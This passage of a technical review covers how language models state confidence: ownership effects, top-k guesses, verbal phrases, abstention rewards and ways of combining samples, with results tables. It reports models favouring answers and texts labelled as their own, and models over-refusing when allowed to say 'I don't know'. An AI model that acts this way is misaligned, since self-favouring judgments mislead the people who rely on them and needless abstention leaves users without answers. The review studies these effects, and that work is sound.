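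The Brier score casts doubt on this gain. It was 0.291 for SampleAvgDev alone, 0.319 for the stated confidence alone and 0.334, the worst of the three, for the combination. Because squared error is convex, a weighted average of two scores can't have a worse Brier score than both of them on the same answers. Something else must have changed between the tests, such as the set of answers or the way the researchers rescaled the scores, and that may also explain part of the drop in ECE.

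### Whether a model trusts an answer more when it is its own

To isolate the effect of ownership, an experiment has to keep the answer the same and change only who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, came close to this with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The first comparison separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format. Each model had a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The tuned version answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark both as plain text and in its usual chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. When the probabilities of the answer letters were used as confidence, the average expected calibration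 error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with plain text and 0.220 with the chat format, so most of the increase came from instruction tuning.

Next, they asked for confidence explicitly in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The model rated all four options, not just its preferred answer, which also shows how it treats wrong answers. For each question, the prompt presented A as the answer and asked for confidence in it, then did the same with B, C and D.

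The final comparison varied where the answer appeared in the prompt. One version put it in the assistant's message, as if the model had just given it. The other put both the question and the answer in the user's message. The table shows the average ECE across the six models.

| Setup | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
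| Tuned model, answer in the assistant's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Putting the answer in the assistant's message rather than the user's raised average confidence by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. A model that tended to agree with users should show the opposite effect, with more confidence in answers from the user's message.

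The effect varied a lot between models. For percentages, it was 0.354 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B. In a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 0.076 for P(True), 0.112 for percentages and 0.222 for phrases, so the effect isn't limited to open models.

### How much the experiment proves

The two prompts differed in more than whose message contained the answer. The follow-up asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's message and "the answer" when it was in the user's message. The assistant-message version also had an extra turn. The measured difference is therefore the combined effect of role, wording and layout. This may not matter much to someone choosing between a second turn and a new session, because the two usually differ in all of these respects.

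Rating every option also makes the improvement in calibration look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Exactly one option in four is correct, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. With the answer in the assistant's message, they added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. With the answer in the user's message, the total was between 135% and 243%. When scores are this inflated, almost anything that lowers them will reduce the ECE, even if it doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

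A constant confidence of 25% would have an ECE of 0 on this test and a Brier score of $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. With the answer in the user's message, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases beat the constant, and narrowly. Moving the answer improved the confidence scores, but they were still a weak guide to which option was correct.

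In ordinary use, a pipeline rates only the answer the model gave, which is right much more than a quarter of the time. Lowering the model's confidence by the same amount could help less, or even make it underconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues partly address this with three tests without listed options. The table gives the increase in ECE when the answer appeared in the assistant's message instead of the user's.

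| Dataset | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU without options | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |

The effect was smaller in most of these tests than with multiple-choice questions, but it was in the same direction in all nine averages. That is good evidence that calibration depends on whether the answer comes from the user or the assistant. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell from it whether discrimination also depends on this. In a plot of individual answers, the confidences for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. More encouragingly, models gave one cluster of wrong answers almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they came from the assistant.

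### Whether a new session makes errors easier to see

Xiong and colleagues proposed self-probing because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. They compared it with other prompts on five kinds of task. On GPT-4, self-probing improved most consistently on the basic one-message prompt, but on GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses worked best. The self-probing prompt also told the model to analyse the possible answer and explain its reasoning, which the basic prompt didn't, so some of the gain on GPT-4 may have come from that instruction rather than from the new session.

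*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing how well models correct errors in their own output with how well they correct the same errors from an outside source. The shortfall for their own errors, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, outside errors prompted 179.5% more correction markers, words such as "but" and "however" that often precede a correction, than the models' own errors did. Since the models could correct the same errors when they came from outside, they had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. These results concern corrections rather than confidence scores, but they support the idea that presenting an answer as someone else's can expose errors.

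Labels also affect newer models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models rated texts higher when a label named the rating model as the author than when it named another model. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled texts, six of the ten gave higher ratings to texts labelled as their own and lower ratings to texts labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. The models were rating quality, which is more subjective than the chance that a fact is correct, but the results suggest that a label such as "another model's answer" may introduce a bias of its own, and that "possible answer" is a safer choice.

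Some of what makes an answer familiar remains after the label is removed. Kim and Kang tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of short questions. They inserted an answer where the model would normally write its own guess, and let the model write only the probability. All the inserted answers therefore had the same role and layout, with no indication in the prompt of who had written them.

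Inserting the model's own answer changed its confidence by at most 0.022 compared with the original reply, as expected if only the text matters. But on questions it had answered wrongly, the model gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct reference answer.

The models were also poor at recognizing correct answers they hadn't written themselves. They gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. The reference answer scored higher in only about a third of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, where several spellings count as correct, confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of an answer than for the first listed alternative. The standard form was closer to how the models usually wrote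 their answers.

The analogy with human reviewers is seriously limited because a colleague brings different knowledge to the work, while a new session relies on what the same model learned in training. If the model wrongly learned that an octahedron has eight vertices, it will probably rate "8" as plausible no matter who seems to have written it. Kadavath and colleagues had already observed that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, even though their setup gave a model no way to distinguish its own tokens from anyone else's.

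The evidence supports asking for confidence in a new session to reduce overconfidence, especially when there are no graded answers to calibrate with. There is less evidence that this improves the ranking of right and wrong answers. If a new session only lowers every score by a similar amount, the AUROC will stay the same, and someone with graded answers could get the same benefit by recalibrating scores given with the answer.

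In a new session, the prompt should say "possible answer" instead of "your previous answer", ask about "the answer", and keep the model's original wording, since rephrasing it can change the score. It is harder to decide whether to include the original reasoning, which gives the model something to check but can also lead it to repeat a mistake. For this reason, the SelfCheck method for mathematics hides the original step while the model redoes it.

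When using fewer calls matters more, one message with several guesses is a reasonable default because it takes only one call. In the tests on GPT-3.5, its raw ECE was lower than the second turn's on two of the three datasets and almost the same on the third. A second turn that asks only for the probability of "your answer" has the least support. It takes an extra call, did worse than one message with a single guess on all three datasets, and keeps the answer in the role that makes models most confident.

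A few hundred graded questions are enough for a rough comparison of placements on a particular model. The answers should stay fixed while only the confidence prompt changes, so that differences in accuracy don't affect the result. The other three placements can be compared this way, but a true one-message prompt can't, because the model writes a new answer along with its confidence. The threshold for the best placement applies only to that prompt and to answers from the same source. Kim and Kang warn that a threshold set on a model's own answers may not suit answers supplied from elsewhere.

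## How to word the confidence question

A confidence question can ask for a number or a phrase, and for one guess or several. It can also ask for reasoning, or offer a reward for saying "I don't know". Much of the evidence comes from two 2023 studies of older models, so an effect's direction is more likely than its size to hold for current models.

### The plain question

The simplest method is to request an answer and a confidence number in one message. Xiong and colleagues used the prompt "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer", and added a note defining confidence as how likely the answer is to be true. They tested it on five models and eight datasets covering common sense, arithmetic, dates, counting, law and business ethics.

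| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Stronger models did better, but even GPT-4's scores were only a weak guide to which answers were right. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, so a scale with 101 values produced about five common scores. Many right answers got the same score as wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect the models were imitating how people write about confidence.

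They then compared the plain prompt with four alternatives on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using five of the datasets. No prompt was best everywhere. The table averages their GPT-3.5 results for the plain prompt and three of the alternatives. (The fourth asks for confidence in a new session.)

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 51% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 67% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
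| Confidence for each step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Several guesses (top-k) | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 |

All three alternatives cut the calibration error substantially but improved the AUROC much less. The prompt with the best confidence scores also had the lowest accuracy.

### A number or a phrase

A prompt can ask for confidence as a phrase instead of a number: "How many vertices does an octahedron have? Give your answer and say whether it is almost certain, likely, unlikely or has almost no chance of being correct." The pipeline must then convert each phrase to a probability.

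Tian and colleagues tried two ways of assigning probabilities to phrases such as "likely". One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested. The other applied histogram binning to graded answers, with phrases as the bins, so if 60% of the model's "likely" answers were right, "likely" became 0.60.

The table gives GPT-4's ECE for phrases and for numbers, with the value after temperature scaling in brackets. (These values use the study's own definition of ECE.)

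| Wording | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, one guess | 0.024 (0.038) | 0.201 (0.084) | 0.350 (0.156) |
| Number, two guesses | 0.025 (0.034) | 0.140 (0.048) | 0.315 (0.112) |
| Number, four guesses | 0.041 (0.039) | 0.056 (0.059) | 0.198 (0.144) |
| Phrase, survey values | 0.051 (0.041) | 0.148 (0.024) | 0.241 (0.151) |
| Phrase, fitted values | 0.056 (0.051) | 0.028 (0.052) | 0.082 (0.105) |

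With survey values, phrases did better than a single number on two datasets and worse on the third. Fitted values look much better on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but fitting them required graded answers, which the unscaled numbers did not use. Temperature-scaled numbers are a fairer comparison. The fitted phrases still do better than these on both datasets, but fitting them used 80% of the questions, while temperature scaling used only 20%.

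Expressing confidence in phrases instead of numbers didn't clearly improve the ranking of answers. On the three datasets, GPT-4's area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage was 0.937, 0.843 and 0.622 with numbers, and 0.931, 0.835 and 0.651 with phrases converted to numbers using survey values.

The survey values can also transfer badly between models. On TriviaQA they gave Llama 2 70B an ECE of 0.179, compared with 0.071 when the model stated a number. A model may be right more or less often when it says "likely" than readers would expect from the word. A number is the simpler choice if no graded answers are available. Phrases are a reasonable alternative with a few hundred graded answers, as long as each phrase appears often enough to estimate its accuracy. Tian and colleagues kept the survey value for any phrase that the model rarely used.

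### The scale and what it measures

Tian and colleagues asked for probabilities from 0.0 to 1.0, while Xiong and colleagues asked for percentages. Neither study compared the two scales, so their results give no strong reason to prefer one. A finer scale won't help much if the model keeps returning 90 and 95.

It matters more that the prompt defines what the number measures. When Xiong and colleagues asked about a proposed answer in a new session, they requested the probability of that answer, "not the one you think correct". Without this instruction, a model asked whether the number of vertices is "8" might prefer "6" and return 95% for its own answer. The pipeline would then record 95% confidence in "8".

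A prompt can also ask for a range of confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompts on models that answer questions about images. One prompt asked for a lower and an upper bound on the confidence in each option. This prompt spread some models' scores over more of the scale, but results got worse across much of the test.

Software also has to find the confidence number in the reply. Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50% if a reply omitted the number or broke the required format. When most scores are above 90%, this seemingly neutral default places every formatting failure among the least trusted answers. Asking again, or at least counting these cases separately, is safer.

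### One guess or several

A top-k prompt asks for alternatives: "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct." For the octahedron, a model that would give "8" 90% confidence as a single answer might give 60% to "8" and 30% to "6" when it has to list four guesses. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong.

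In the results above, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056 on SciQ and from 0.350 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, where a single guess was already well calibrated, the ECE rose slightly. Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B also improved on SciQ and TruthfulQA and hardly changed on TriviaQA.

After temperature scaling, GPT-4's advantage from giving four guesses shrank to 0.025 on SciQ and 0.012 on TruthfulQA. Most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall, which recalibration could also do.

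Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that top-k prompts can also improve discrimination. GPT-3.5's average AUROC was 0.65 with top-k prompts and 0.56 with the plain question. The largest gains were on dates and business ethics. The effect on ECE is less certain because the paper reports conflicting values for the same method. For GSM8K and the date questions, one table gives 0.196 and 0.261, while another gives 0.398 and 0.401. The higher pair would raise the average ECE from 0.18 to 0.25, about the same as for reasoning first.

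The guesses should be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Neither study's prompt stated this rule. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites later work in which the sum often exceeded 1. It also describes a 2025 study that asked for a full distribution adding up to 1. This improved calibration for several models on questions with a fixed set of answers, but made it worse for Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

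The main drawback of top-k prompts is that they lower accuracy on questions that need working out. The prompt tells the model to return only guesses and probabilities, and GPT-3.5 got 22.8% of the GSM8K problems right this way, compared with 80.3% when it reasoned first. Top-k is therefore best suited to short factual questions. For mathematics, the model could reason first and then list several answers, but neither 2023 study tested that combination.

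### Several estimates of one probability

Jhang tested a related method, asking the model for several probabilities for the same statement. The prompt begins "Give 5 probability estimates that the statement is true", and the model must also give each estimate a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is the weighted mean.

Suppose the estimates are 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40%, with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The weighted mean is 85%, the plain average is 73%, and the estimate with the most weight is 95%. How the estimates are combined therefore matters as much here as it does for samples.

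Jhang measured how models change a probability when they get new information. He or she described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, sometimes adding a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but less strongly if there is a water festival nearby. The test covered 15 set-ups, mostly different models. The table shows how often the probabilities were extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%) and how many percentage points they moved in the expected direction on average.

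| Model | Extreme, one estimate | Extreme, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

Asking for five estimates and averaging them reduced the share of extreme values in all 15 set-ups. Part of this reduction comes from the averaging itself, because if one estimate is 100%, any different estimate must be lower and pulls the score towards the middle. In the two small models, the method also removed much of the score's response to evidence, but the larger models lost little or none of it.

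The highest-weighted estimate preserved more of the movement than the weighted mean in 14 of the 15 set-ups, and the weighted mean preserved more than the plain average. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

The study can't show whether the five-estimate scores were better calibrated, because the statements had no known true probabilities. The models also judged statements they were given rather than their own answers. The method is worth trying in a confidence pipeline when a strong model gives 95% or 100% too often, but only if you have graded answers to check the result against.

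The small models' scores were also noisy. When Jhang repeated the same single-estimate question, the reported probability changed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B, but only 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A five-point difference between two answers from a small model may therefore be noise.

### Reasoning before the answer

The two 2023 studies seem to disagree about whether a model should reason before it answers. Tian and colleagues tested three prompts with reasoning on GPT-3.5, and none consistently improved calibration. When they asked for confidence in a second turn, reasoning before the answer lowered the ECE slightly on all three datasets, for example from 0.131 to 0.110 on TriviaQA. After temperature scaling, the version with reasoning was slightly worse on all three.

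Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on four of five datasets, but most of the change came from better answers. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the ECE to the accuracy therefore gives an estimate of the average confidence:

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, plain | ECE, reasoning | Implied confidence, plain | Implied confidence, reasoning |
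|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.0% | 80.3% | 0.66 | 0.10 | 94% | 90% |
| Dates | 47.0% | 73.2% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 95% | 96% |
| StrategyQA | 65.8% | 67.9% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 92% | 90% |
| Law | 45.5% | 51.7% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 90% | 89% |
| Business ethics | 67.0% | 61.0% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 90% | 91% |

The model was about 90% to 96% confident whether or not it reasoned. On GSM8K, reasoning raised its accuracy to near that level, so the ECE fell. On business ethics, accuracy dropped and the ECE rose. This difference in accuracy probably explains much of the disagreement, since Tian and colleagues used factual questions, where step-by-step reasoning is less likely to improve the answer.

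GPT-4's results on GSM8K are an extreme case. With the plain question, its ECE was 0.310 and its AUROC was 0.81, so its confidence was too high but did help to identify errors. With reasoning, it gave 100% confidence to every answer, so its ECE improved to 0.064 but its AUROC fell to 0.5.

More recent results are also mixed. Dang and colleagues found that prompting Qwen2-VL-7B to reason first cut its ECE from 16.77 to 6.99 (on a scale of 100) on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The same change worsened the calibration of another open model, MiniCPM-V-2.6. They suggest that forced reasoning may add noise when a model is already well calibrated. On MathVista, a harder set of visual mathematics problems, every model had an ECE above 20 with every prompt.

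Many newer models reason before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so users choose how much reasoning they do. In Jhang's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave extreme probabilities 38.8% of the time at low effort and 32.3% at high effort. Jhang also cites *ProbCOPA* (2026), a study of eight reasoning models that found no significant difference between low and high reasoning budgets. Both studies compare the probabilities models give for statements supplied to them, so they don't show how effort affects a model's confidence in its own answers.

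For tasks such as mathematics, reasoning first is still worthwhile because it improves the answers. The calibration data then have to come from runs with the same prompt and reasoning effort.

### Confidence for each step

A prompt can also tell the model to divide a problem into steps and "give your confidence in each step". Xiong and colleagues multiplied the step confidences $C_i$ to score the whole solution:

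$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

This is correct if each $C_i$ is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were right, and if one wrong step always spoils the answer. Stated confidences rarely meet these conditions. A model that habitually gives 95% will have a lower score for a longer solution even if the extra steps are trivial:

| Steps, each at 0.95 | Score |
|---|---|
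| 3 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.36 |

The same solution could therefore score 0.86 or 0.74 depending on whether the model wrote it as three long steps or six short ones. Some of the penalty for extra steps may be useful, because longer problems are often harder, but it can also make an overconfident model look calibrated by accident.

The step method changed GPT-3.5's average ECE very little compared with reasoning followed by a single confidence score. It lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.27 on law but raised it from 0.10 to 0.22 on GSM8K. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on dates and by 0.04 to 0.05 on GSM8K and business ethics, and barely changed on the other two datasets. The step scores may therefore contain some extra information about which solutions are wrong.

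Taking the $n$th root of the product is one way to remove the effect of length, and it gives 0.95 for every row in the table. But it also hides a single weak step in a long solution, so it is worth testing the lowest step confidence instead. Xiong and colleagues evaluated only the product.

### Instructions to be cautious and rewards for abstaining

Telling a model to be careful has little effect on its confidence. Xiong and colleagues added either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" to a reasoning prompt for GPT-3.5. The confident version had an ECE of 0.274 and an AUROC of 0.568, and the cautious version had an ECE of 0.281 and an AUROC of 0.595. Dang and colleagues asked models to act as a cautious and humble expert. Some models gave lower scores, but still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

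A more specific approach is to tell the model what an error costs. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined three elements in one prompt:

- a request for a stated confidence along with the answer
- a list of rewards, usually +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"
- five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence"

The rewards exist only as text in the prompt and don't train the model. They do imply a threshold. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. Answering is better than abstaining when $2p - 1 > 0.4$, so the model should answer only if $p$ is above 0.7. For rewards of $+\alpha$, $-\beta$ and $+\gamma$, the general condition is

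$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

A model can easily reduce its errors by refusing most questions. To check for this, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. The confidence threshold in the third row was set so that the model answered as many questions as it did with I-CALM.

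| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

When simply allowed to abstain, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM avoided this excessive abstention, but for GPT-5 mini it chose which questions to answer slightly less well than a threshold on stated confidence did. It improved calibration, lowering the ECE over all questions from 0.172 to 0.104 and the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.186.

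I-CALM did better on the other two models. Averaged over all three, it scored 28.7% higher on abstention quality (the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld) than the strongest alternative answering the same number of questions. In tests of the separate elements, the reward for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking for confidence helped prevent too many refusals, and the principles focused abstentions more on likely errors.

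GPT-5 mini didn't follow the rewards precisely. If every answer had met the threshold of 0.7, about 70% or more should have been right, but only 64.5% were. The average reward per answer was therefore $0.645 - 0.355 = 0.29$, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. Someone who needs a particular accuracy can't get it just by calculating the right rewards and putting them in the prompt. A threshold on stated confidence is easier to adjust, because you can change it after the model has answered, while changing the rewards means running every question again.

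## How to combine agreement and stated confidence into one score

A pipeline that samples five answers and asks for a confidence with each has to combine the answers and confidences into one score. This is simplest for short answers, such as a name, a date or an option letter, because software can count how often each one occurs.

Suppose four samples answer A, with stated confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, and a fifth answers B with 0.95. The score for A can range from 0.28 to 0.86, depending on the rule used to combine agreement and confidence.

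### Counting the answers

The simplest rule is to use the agreement share as the score. Four of the five samples answer A, so A scores 0.80. If B were the main response, it would score 0.20. Many studies avoid the second case by taking the most common answer as the main response.

As Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, point out, this share ignores how the remaining samples divide. They compare it with two other measures. One uses entropy, which is 0 when all samples agree and grows as they spread over more answers. If $m$ different answers have shares $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the score is

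$$\text{Ent} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log m}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i$$

If every sample agrees, the fraction becomes 0/0, so the software has to set the score to 1. The other measure, first-second distance, is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common.

| Answers | Agreement | Entropy score | First-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
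| 50% A, 49% B, eight others share 1% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 50% A, nine others share 50% equally | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Lyu and colleagues use the last two rows to show a difference that agreement doesn't capture. The entropy score and first-second distance both capture it, but in opposite directions. When the model is choosing between only two answers, the entropy score is high, while first-second distance is low because the second answer is nearly as common as A.

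The entropy score also rates the near-tie in the second row above the clear majority in the first, because $\log m$ is much larger for ten answers than for two. If the number of samples is fixed, dividing by its logarithm instead would avoid this.

Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from 11 models on nine sets of reasoning problems. The table gives Brier scores for six of the models. The last column shows the best method that didn't use agreement, which was stated confidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, P(True) for Codex, and token probabilities for the open models.

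| Model | Agreement | Entropy score | First-second distance | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo 7B, also trained on human feedback | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

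Using samples at all mattered more than the choice of measure. Lyu and colleagues recommend entropy or first-second distance for models trained on human feedback and plain agreement for other models, but only the two Olmo models isolate the effect of that training. One possible reason for the recommendation is that this training makes a model repeat itself more, which inflates agreement. First-second distance is never higher than agreement, so it partly corrects for this. Later calibration could also correct for it.

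Three to five samples gave much better scores than one, and the gains usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting fails when samples give the same answer in different words. Suppose a model answers a question about Hillary Clinton's birthplace with "Chicago", "Chicago, Illinois", "She was born in Chicago", "Illinois" and "New York". Exact matching treats these as five different answers, so the entropy $H$ reaches its maximum of $\log 5 = 1.61$.

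*Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning first and then applies the same formula to the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{G} p(G) \log p(G)$$

The first four answers are compatible, so the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy falls to 0.50.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this method in 2023, using an NLI classifier to compare two answers in both directions. *CAR* (2026), a method for ranking retrieved documents, prompts a language model for the same entailment and contradiction labels. CAR groups two answers if neither direction is a contradiction and at least one is an entailment. For example, it groups "Chicago" with "Illinois" because "Chicago" entails the less specific "Illinois".

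The order of the answers can affect how they are grouped. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. If "Illinois" came first, "Chicago" and "Springfield" could both join it, although they contradict each other. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instead has GPT-5-mini sort all the answers in one prompt. The paper notes that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of detail, so a sample of the groups is worth reading.

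Someone who can see token probabilities can also weight each answer by its probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) adds up the probabilities in each group but doesn't rescale the totals to sum to 1. Rescaling could make one group look dominant even when every group has a tiny probability. But the unscaled totals can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities.

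Entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer is the main response. In the example, "New York" would get the same low entropy as "Chicago". A pipeline that uses entropy should therefore check that the main response belongs to the largest group.

### Weighting answers by stated confidence

None of these measures uses the confidences in the original example. Xiong and colleagues propose a rule called Avg-Conf that does, by giving each sample a weight equal to its stated confidence $C_i$:

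$$\text{Avg-Conf} = \frac{\text{sum of } C_i \text{ over the samples that match the main response}}{\text{sum of } C_i \text{ over all samples}}$$

The four confidences for A add up to 3.45. B's confidence is 0.95, so the score is $3.45/4.40 = 0.78$. If B's confidence had been 0.50, the score would have been $3.45/3.95 = 0.87$.

If all five confidences were equal, the score would be 0.80, the same as the agreement share. Stated confidence therefore helps only when it varies, and models often give nearly the same number every time. If every confidence is between 0.80 and 1.00, a four-to-one split scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

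Avg-Conf also ignores the overall level of confidence. Five samples that all answer A with a confidence of 0.20 get a score of 1, the same as five with a confidence of 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the stated confidence within the majority group, which ignores how many samples disagree. This method gives A a score of 0.86, and the score would be the same if three samples answered B instead of one.

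**Pair-Rank**, also from Xiong and colleagues, combines several replies to a top-k prompt. It uses only the order of the guesses, on the theory that a model may rank two answers correctly even when its probabilities are too high. The method gives each answer $u$ a probability $P(u)$ and assumes that $u$ comes before $v$ in a list with probability

$$\Pr(u \succ v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}$$

Software then finds the probabilities, adding up to 1, that make the observed orderings most likely. If A and B are the only answers and A comes before B in four of five lists, the best fit is $P(A) = 0.8$. If A comes first in every list, the best fit is $P(A) = 1$, even if the model stated only 40% confidence in A each time.

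### What the first comparison found

Xiong and colleagues tested three ways of getting several answers from GPT-3.5. They repeated the question, reworded it, or added a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a randomly generated answer, assuming that a model is more likely to keep its answer if it is sure. For each method, they collected five responses, had the model reason before answering, and used the share of answers that agreed as the score.

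| Method | Responses | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, law | AUROC, mean of five datasets | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.548 | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.250 |
| Stated confidence, top-k prompt | 1 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.652 | 0.178 |
| Same question | 5 | 0.927 | 0.656 | 0.730 | 0.187 |
| Reworded question | 5 | 0.744 | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.243 |
| Misleading hints | 5 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.696 | 0.173 |

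On GSM8K, agreement among five samples separated right from wrong answers very well, while a single stated confidence did so at close to chance level. Wrong calculations tend to produce different numbers, so low agreement makes them easy to spot. On professional law, no method scored above 0.66.

Most of the advantage of repeating the question comes from GSM8K. Averaged over the other four datasets, AUROC was 0.68 for both repeating and rewording, 0.65 for misleading hints and 0.67 for the top-k prompt, which needed only one response. Rewording did worst on GSM8K, perhaps because a paraphrase of a math problem can easily lose a condition.

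Misleading hints also worked better when they were tentative than when they were confident or cited an expert. The stronger hints may make a model abandon a correct answer.

Xiong and colleagues then compared rules for combining five top-k replies from GPT-4 on six datasets.

| Rule | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | AUROC, GSM8K | Mean AUROC, other five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | 0.120 | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.634 |
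| Avg-Conf | 0.115 or 0.148 | 0.669 | 0.410 | 0.721 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 | 0.803 | 0.651 |

They conclude that Pair-Rank is better for calibration and Avg-Conf is better for telling right answers from wrong ones. The results support the first claim, but the ECE of 0.028 that they highlight comes from a single sports dataset, and Pair-Rank's ECE on law was 0.153.

The claim about Avg-Conf is weaker. Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets, but it did worse than guessing on GSM8K, and the three rules have almost the same mean AUROC.

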